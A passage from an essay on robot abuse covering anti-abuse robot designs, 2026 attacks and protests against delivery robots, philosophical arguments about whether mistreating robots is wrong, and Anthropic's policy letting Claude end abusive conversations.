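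Shelly is large enough for five to seven children to play with at once, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, and this may be part of the reason it works. Jason J. Choi of Naver Labs, one of its developers, told FAD Magazine that when one child's abuse made Shelly stop, the others often complained and eventually restrained each other. In the Osaka mall, more children meant more abuse, but when Shelly stopped, the whole group lost the chance to play with it, which gave the children a reason to intervene.

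This solution suits a toy better than a working robot. If a delivery robot hid in its shell for 14 seconds, it would help anyone trying to delay it. Withdrawal can also annoy adults. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot in a cathedral that ended a conversation when visitors kept straying from the subject of the building. One of them then called it "a whore". The robot had a female-sounding voice, and the insult resembles the sexual abuse of female chatbots that worried De Angeli. This single incident can't establish that withdrawal provokes people, and the visitors were already being difficult.

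### Anger

Nishiwaki and colleagues instead made the robot react more strongly. They asked ten members of their laboratory how they would behave if they were angry and in the robot's place, and used the answers to design three kinds of anger. When furious, the robot spoke loudly, quickly and in a higher pitch, turned from side to side and swung its arm. When quietly angry, it looked down and spoke in a low voice, as if about to explode. When scolding, it lectured the child about bullying in rather adult language, which the researchers hoped would make it seem intelligent.

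The anger the robot showed depended on a score from 0 to 100, which rose by two points for every second someone blocked it and fell by half a point for every second nobody did. The robot showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95, so a child who kept blocking a robot with a score of 0 saw mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48.

In the experiment, 23 children aged seven to nine each spent four six-minute breaks in a room with a patrolling Robovie. The robot showed one kind of anger in each of three breaks, and in the remaining break it only asked the child to move. It wore a different hat and name tag each time to suggest that it was a different robot. An adult working with the researchers stood in the robot's way, invited the child to do the same, and then went to a corner.

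Children blocked the robot that acted furious 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the robot that showed no anger (p = .011). Quiet and scolding anger made no significant difference to this number. None of the three kinds of anger significantly reduced the total time children spent blocking the robot, apparently because a few children carried on for a long time however it reacted.

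The researchers suspect that fury worked because it frightened the children, though they did not measure fear directly. Nine children called the furious robot scary, but seven said the same of the scolding robot, which had no significant effect. Perceived intelligence does not seem to explain the result, since children rated the furious robot as less intelligent than the calm one. This casts some doubt on the hammer experiment's suggestion that people treat a clever robot more gently, although blocking a robot is much milder than destroying one.

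It is unclear how far the result applies to a shopping mall. An adult had encouraged these children to block the robot, so many may not have thought they were doing anything wrong. Nishiwaki and his colleagues reply that children in public places also start by copying others. But each child was alone with the robot and the adult, and the Osaka study found that abuse was most likely in groups. A robot's anger might scare a child on their own but entertain a group. Thirteen of the 23 children said that they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it. Children who met the same robot every week might also soon learn that its shouting has no consequences.

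### Distress signals and manipulation

A robot can also appeal to bystanders. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a robot's emotional reactions to abuse led onlookers to intervene, and another in which other robots' reactions prompted people to help the abused robot. Both studies used small robots and had only two people present. A robot's distress may therefore influence witnesses more than abusers, who have already decided to continue. This would also fit the 2018 experiment, in which most people switched the robot off despite its pleas.

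Some people object that such signals are manipulative. A robot that says it is frightened when it feels no fear gets people to act on a false belief. The objection is serious for children, because most of those who met Robovie did not believe that anyone was controlling it. Another problem is that anger may work by scaring people. Nishiwaki and his colleagues ask who would be responsible if an angry robot frightened a child excessively, and they acknowledge the view that robots should never do this, even if it is the best way to stop abuse. On that view, adults should teach children not to abuse robots, as they teach them not to mistreat animals.

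One argument for letting robots show distress or anger is that designers already give them cheerful voices and friendly faces, and few people complain that the cheerfulness is fake. It is hard to see why only unpleasant emotions should be off limits. A show of distress or anger also correctly signals that people should stop what they are doing. Nishiwaki and his colleagues suggest that a school might accept limited use of anger if parents and teachers agreed, and that a robot should show anger only at children who persistently ignore polite requests.

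The objection is strongest when a signal works only because people believe it. Shelly's hiding looks like fear, but it also stops the game for 14 seconds, even for a child who knows the tortoise feels nothing. A plea for mercy has no such effect on someone who knows it is a recording. Designers who want to avoid manipulation therefore have a reason to prefer consequences to displays of emotion. A plain request to move is the most honest method, but it is also one of the least effective.

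### Attacks on delivery robots in 2026

Researchers tested these designs mostly on children who were playing. The attacks on food-delivery robots in American cities in 2026 involved adults, some of whom had an audience or a cause. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and pounded a robot, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. The video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI," had nearly 2.5 million views.

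Another man in Los Angeles kicked a robot, crouched to look into its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. The eye contact suggests that he was treating the robot, at least in play, as someone to insult, and not just swearing at it as people do at cars and printers. Jag Gonzalez, who had set the same robot back on its wheels three hours earlier, tried to stop him.

These are striking cases that a newspaper collected, and nobody can work out how common attacks are without knowing how many deliveries the robots made. The motives are also uncertain. The Sacramento caption may be a political statement, a joke or a way to attract viewers. But a food delivery robot is an easy target for someone angry about AI, because it is one of the few forms of the technology that people can physically attack.

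### Protest and the definition of abuse

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, had a much clearer motive. She was protesting against the loss of work for human couriers, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). She regularly stood in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia and held them up for a few minutes. On 14 October 2026, police arrested her for disorderly conduct after she blocked an Uber Eats robot. She said that the First Amendment protected her right to protest, and told CNN's Zoe Sottile that she had thought she "had more rights than the robot did" (*This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, 2026).

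She is arguably a robot abuser under the Osaka definition, because she repeatedly blocked robots and a blocked delivery robot cannot fulfil its role. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* defines robot abuse more narrowly, as actions against robots that resemble aggression between humans, which seems to fit her less well. Someone who blocked a human courier for a few minutes would be a nuisance, but pickets do much the same to lorry drivers, and most people would not call that abuse.

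Brščić and his colleagues needed a definition that would help them predict and prevent interference with a robot's work. Motives hardly matter for that purpose, and a company that wants to know why its deliveries are late could reasonably count Marvin's protest as abuse along with the children's behavior. But calling her protest "abuse" also suggests that she was in the wrong, when part of what she disputes is whether companies should be replacing couriers with robots.

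An exemption for protest would be a problem because the men in Sacramento could claim it too. A protester's sincerity is hard to check, and a sincere protester can still be violent. Describing the conduct and the motive separately would be more useful. Marvin obstructed a robot to make a point about jobs, while the Sacramento men battered one, whatever their reason. The word "offensive" in the Osaka definition leaves some room for this distinction, since standing in a robot's way to object to its owner's business is not necessarily an offence against the robot.

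The distinction also matters for prevention. Shelly takes the fun out of hitting a robot, and the furious Robovie probably frightened some children, but neither method addresses objections to having robots on the street. An escape planner might steer a delivery robot around Marvin, but she would still have her complaint about the couriers.

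## Whether mistreating a robot is wrong

Someone who smashes another person's delivery robot wrongs its owner, whatever the robot's moral status. It is harder to say whether robot abuse is wrong when the owner permits it or is the abuser. Philosophers have argued that it wrongs the robot, that it harms other people or animals, and that it shows bad character regardless of its consequences. Any one of these arguments can fail without undermining the others.

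### Wronging the robot

The most direct argument is that people can wrong any moral patient by damaging its interests, that some robots are moral patients, and that abuse damages their interests. Most of the dispute is about whether any robot is a moral patient.

*From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* reports that theorists most often require a moral patient to be able to feel pain or pleasure, though some accept more general properties such as autonomy or goal-directedness. The robots in the classic studies are poor candidates, since the Microbug in the hammer experiment only followed light and the complaints of the robot in the shock experiment were scripted. The Microbug had a goal in a minimal sense, but so does a solar panel that turns to follow the sun, which suggests that goal-directedness is too weak a standard.

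According to Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023) in *Social Robots and Society*, John Danaher proposes that we give robots moral consideration if they consistently behave like beings that have moral status, whatever is happening inside them. Carissa Véliz disagrees because she thinks machines without consciousness or feelings are "moral zombies" however they behave. The robots in the classic studies would probably fail Danaher's test. A few pleading lines in a ten-minute session are hardly consistent behaviour, and in several studies a hidden operator controlled the robot.

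Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think a robot's moral standing depends on whether people treat it, or are disposed to treat it, as a member of the moral community, and that it is a mistake to start from the robot's properties. One attraction of this relational view is that it doesn't depend on consciousness, which is hard to define and even harder to detect in a machine. Chris Wareham defends a version based on the Ubuntu idea that we become persons through other persons.

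When Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting older models of its robot dog AIBO, some owners in Japan saw this as the death of their pets, and people held funerals for the dogs. On the relational view, someone who smashed one of these dogs might wrong the dog as well as its owner. Vincent Müller finds such views deeply misguided. He thinks we can wrong an owner who is attached to a robot, but can no more wrong the robot itself than we can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

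If the robot dog's owner has died and nobody else cares about it, Müller would presumably say that smashing it wrongs nobody. A relational theorist might have to agree, unless the wider community has come to accept robot dogs. But if the dog loses its moral standing when the owner's affection ends, it is unclear what that standing added beyond the affection itself.

A more common objection is that the relational view makes moral standing depend on appearance. People warm to a robot because of its face, voice and movements, so a manufacturer could raise a product's standing by making it cuter, while a repulsive creature that could suffer might have none. People have also refused to treat other humans as persons, and those humans still had moral standing. A relational theorist can reply that the people who refused were relating to others badly, but this reply requires a standard for relating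 well. The obvious standard is whether the other being can be hurt, which is one of its properties.

### Bryson's advice to builders

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function, yet well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that such concern is misplaced and harmful. People may spend time and money on machines that they would otherwise spend on each other, and organisations may blame a robot for decisions that humans made. By "slaves" she means non-human servants that people own.

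Bryson argues that builders are obliged to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. They should back up a robot's memory continuously and give it a mass-produced body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. In her view, people can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a car or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. A robot could still detect and report ill treatment, and even avoid the abuser, without suffering. The Osaka robot with the escape planner was roughly of this kind.

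Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, grants that a society could treat machines as moral patients, since societies already give that status to particular books and flags. She asks whether it should and who would benefit, and concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. In a 2016 addition to a blog post, *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she argues that we should not own moral subjects but will own whatever we manufacture, so we should not manufacture moral subjects.

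This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how to treat a moral patient that somebody has built anyway. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI with no morally relevant differences from humans would deserve similar consideration, and that we would probably owe it something extra for having created it. Bryson could agree and treat this as a reason not to create such an AI.

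In practice, builders can follow Bryson's advice only if they know which designs can suffer. She thinks they don't have to settle whether machines can have experiences, because they can avoid building motivation systems that include suffering. She also wrote in 2016 that no existing AI system suffered. It is easy to believe that a Microbug doesn't suffer, but harder to be sure about a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, because its developers train it on huge amounts of text and do not design its motives part by part.

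### Abusive conversations with Claude

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let two of its language models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer chat interfaces in extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) gives possible AI welfare as the main reason. The company was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but wanted easy ways to reduce the risk in case they did. In tests before release, it had found that Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" when users kept seeking harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

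The restrictions kept the inconvenience to users small. Claude was to end a conversation only if several attempts to redirect it had failed or the user asked Claude to end it, and not if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user could start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the change in October. The company can warn, restrict or ban users who break its rules. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic told users the new rule covers only extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and not ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing.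 EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in the coding tool Claude Code.

Letting a model leave an abusive conversation is a reasonable precaution if there is even a small chance that abuse harms the model and letting it leave has almost no downside. This argument does not show that the models are moral patients. A system trained on human writing may produce the language of distress whether or not it feels anything, so Anthropic's observations are weak evidence of suffering. The observations are also about conversations, so if a company put a language model in a robot, they would give us little reason to think that kicking the robot's leg hurt it.

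### Harm to people and animals

Immanuel Kant thought that animals have no moral status because they are not rational, but that cruelty to them is still wrong. His reasoning, which Sparrow (2020) calls the "cruel habits" argument in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, is that people who are insensitive to the suffering of animals are more likely to treat other people badly. The duty to be gentle with a dog is therefore an indirect duty that we owe to people. Sparrow cites Kate Darling, who researches human-robot interaction, among those who extend the argument to robots. In this version, people have a reason not to mistreat robots because doing so makes them more likely to mistreat people or animals.

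The comparison with animals is imperfect. Someone who beats a dog learns to ignore real pain, whereas someone who kicks a robot, knowing that it feels nothing, ignores only the appearance of pain and may be able to tell the two apart. The argument therefore needs evidence that mistreating robots, specifically, affects how people treat others.

BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* reports that limited research has not settled whether mistreating robots and talking agents makes people treat others worse. The link that Darling and her colleagues found between empathy and hesitation suggests that character affects how people treat robots, but not that mistreating robots changes it. People respond differently to physical robots than to characters on a screen, which makes spillover more plausible from robots than from video games but does not show that it happens. The shock, hammer and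 mallet experiments did not test whether participants treated people any worse afterwards.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign some people to mistreat a robot and others to do something equally vigorous to an ordinary object, then observe how both groups treat a person. Even this would show only a short-term effect. The worry is usually about habits, such as whether a child who grows up kicking a robot dog will find it easier to kick a real one, and a change over years is hard to trace to a single cause. Parents had a similar worry about voice assistants, and Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage children to say please and thank you, but the companies' response doesn't show that the parents were right.

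Researchers have studied violent games and pornography for much longer than robot abuse, but Sparrow describes them as split into two camps that scorn each other. One considers it obvious that violent or sexist media make people more violent or sexist. The other finds little or no evidence of this and points out that media violence has had no demonstrable effect on national crime rates. Even if the camps agreed, their conclusion might not apply to robots, because someone who kicks a robot is practising kicking, while a player only presses buttons.

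Some people make the opposite prediction, that abusing robots is a harmless outlet for aggression that might otherwise hurt someone. The evidence for this is no better. In 2010 Bryson mentioned preliminary evidence that sexual assaults had fallen as internet access spread, but this is only a correlation and doesn't involve robots. Sparrow notes that the outlet theory also assumes that what people do to robots affects how they treat others. Roboticists who hope that robots will educate children assume something similar. But evidence that children can learn arithmetic from a robot would not settle whether people learn cruelty by hitting one, because the two kinds of learning are different.

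Bryson considers spillover the best argument against her view. She answers it with the fourth of the UK's Principles of Robotics, which says that robots should not look deceptive and that owners should be able to find out how they work. People could then enjoy a robot as they enjoy a fictional character, without mistaking it for a moral patient. This would probably reduce the risk of spillover, though not remove it. The virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment suggested that people can feel for a victim they know is artificial, so they may also get used to suppressing that feeling.

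### Harm to witnesses

Robot abuse might also harm the people who see it. Nazir, Lebrun and Li (2023), in *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, cite studies in which people who saw colleagues being bullied had more stress and a higher risk of depression, and others in which seeing bullying at school predicted mental health risks. They add that people judge abusing a robot to be as immoral as abusing a human, and conclude that for witnesses it hardly matters that the robot feels nothing.

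Bartneck and Keijsers's findings about moral judgements do not show that watching someone abuse a robot is as harmful as watching someone abuse a person. Their results do not prove that people judge the two alike, and two acts can seem equally wrong without being equally harmful to watch. Someone who sees a colleague being bullied may know the victim, fear being next, and have to work with the bully for years. A passer-by who sees a man kick a delivery robot has fewer such worries.

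People who watched someone torture a toy dinosaur felt worse afterwards, which is direct evidence of a milder harm. Sparrow challenges arguments based on such distress by asking why anyone should find the act so upsetting if there is nothing wrong with it. If people are upset only because they think the act is wrong, their distress cannot be what makes it wrong. But distress does not always depend on a moral judgement. The viewer who found it morally acceptable to pull the legs off a spider-like robot still felt hurt. Such distress gives people a reason not to torment robots in front of others, particularly children, but not a reason to avoid doing it alone.

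### Cruelty without a victim

Sparrow draws on virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character traits they express or form, because he wants an argument that does not depend on evidence about spillover. He argues that vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. In his view, only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so someone who enjoys it shows real cruelty, even if they never hurt a person or an animal.

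Sparrow supports this with imagined cases. In one, a man becomes increasingly enraged as he beats a realistic robot dog that cowers and cries out, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another, a man is polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it viciously. In a third, a person builds a robot that looks like their former partner and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects most people to find something wrong in each case, even though the abuser owns the robot and it feels nothing.

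The butler case is probably the most convincing, but we may condemn the man because we infer that he is already a racist, not because of what he does to the robot. The beating would then be evidence of a vice rather than a wrong in itself. Sparrow could reply that acting on racist contempt is also wrong, and that a decent person who noticed such contempt in himself would try to resist it.

Sparrow also discusses a 2015 video in which a man kicks Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers called this cruel. It probably was not cruel by Sparrow's standard, because nothing suggests that the man enjoyed the idea of hurting the robot.

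Sparrow answers the objection that nothing is cruel if nothing can suffer by comparing cruelty to robots with attempted murder. We judge an attempted murderer almost as harshly as a murderer, even if the attempt was too incompetent to work. An attempt to cause a robot pain is likewise bound to fail, but it still expresses a cruel disposition.

The comparison with attempted murder works well for someone who believes the robot can feel pain, but less well for someone who knows it cannot, because attempted murderers think their victims can die. To criticise someone who knows the robot feels nothing, Sparrow has to rely on the broader claim that it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour. That claim would also apply to many people who enjoy violent games or stories about murderers. It is more plausible if limited to people who enjoy the suffering itself, and not the suspense,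 the skill or the noise. But then an observer cannot tell that someone is cruel just by seeing them kick a robot.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in BBC Science Focus, makes a different argument from virtue. She says that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because they are not developing any of the traits that make up human excellence. This argument does not require a victim, but it criticizes how someone spends their life, so it hardly applies to a single kick.

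### Why kindness to robots may not count

Sparrow thinks cruelty to a robot is blameworthy but does not think kindness to one is admirable. He sees nothing virtuous in patting a robot dog every day, taking it for "walks" and speaking to it gently. He admits he has not tested how many people share this intuition, though in his experience many of those who hear his talks do.

He gives two reasons for the asymmetry. First, we give people less credit for failed good intentions than blame for bad ones. When an attempt to help was never going to work, we doubt that the person really wanted to help. Second, Aristotle held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A person with practical wisdom would know that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Cruelty doesn't require this wisdom, so a person can still be cruel to a robot.

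Sparrow allows exceptions. Someone who winces when a person kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, and someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may be showing real kindness. He finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs. But people kiss photographs of absent children, and nobody thinks they are deluded or that their affection is for the paper. A robot dog could perhaps stand in for a dog that has died in the same way.

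The asymmetry therefore seems too strict, but the case against cruelty does not depend on it. The asymmetry matters more for robots designed to teach kindness. On Sparrow's view, a child who strokes a robot tortoise is not yet being kind, although the habit might still be worth encouraging if it carried over into gentler treatment of animals.

### The child and the student

Suppose a child in a shopping mall hits a robot, believing that it feels pain. The belief does not make the robot a moral patient, so the child does not wrong it. Kant's argument applies more strongly to this child than to most adults, because the child overrides sympathy for pain they believe is real, as someone who beats a dog does. Researchers do not yet know whether this makes children rougher with people. Sparrow's comparison with a failed attempt fits this case exactly, because the child tries to hurt the robot and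 fails only because they are wrong that it can feel pain.

The child may still deserve little blame. Many of the children in the studies were curious about how the robot would react, and young children are still learning what it means to hurt someone. But an adult has a good reason to stop the child, and explaining that the robot feels nothing would not be enough. That explanation would not teach the child that it is wrong to hit something they think they are hurting.

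Suppose a student smashes a Microbug because an experimenter insists. The robot cannot suffer, and its owner has asked for it to be destroyed. One reluctant act seems unlikely to form a habit, although nobody has measured this. The student is the person most likely to be harmed, and the experimenter is mainly responsible for that. The student is not being cruel if they are sure that the robot is only a machine and take no pleasure in the idea of its pain.

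The student who called the hammer experiment inhumane but went along with it is a different case. If the student meant the protest, the fault was obeying an authority against their own conscience, not cruelty. Milgram was studying that weakness, and it would be a weakness even though the robot felt nothing.
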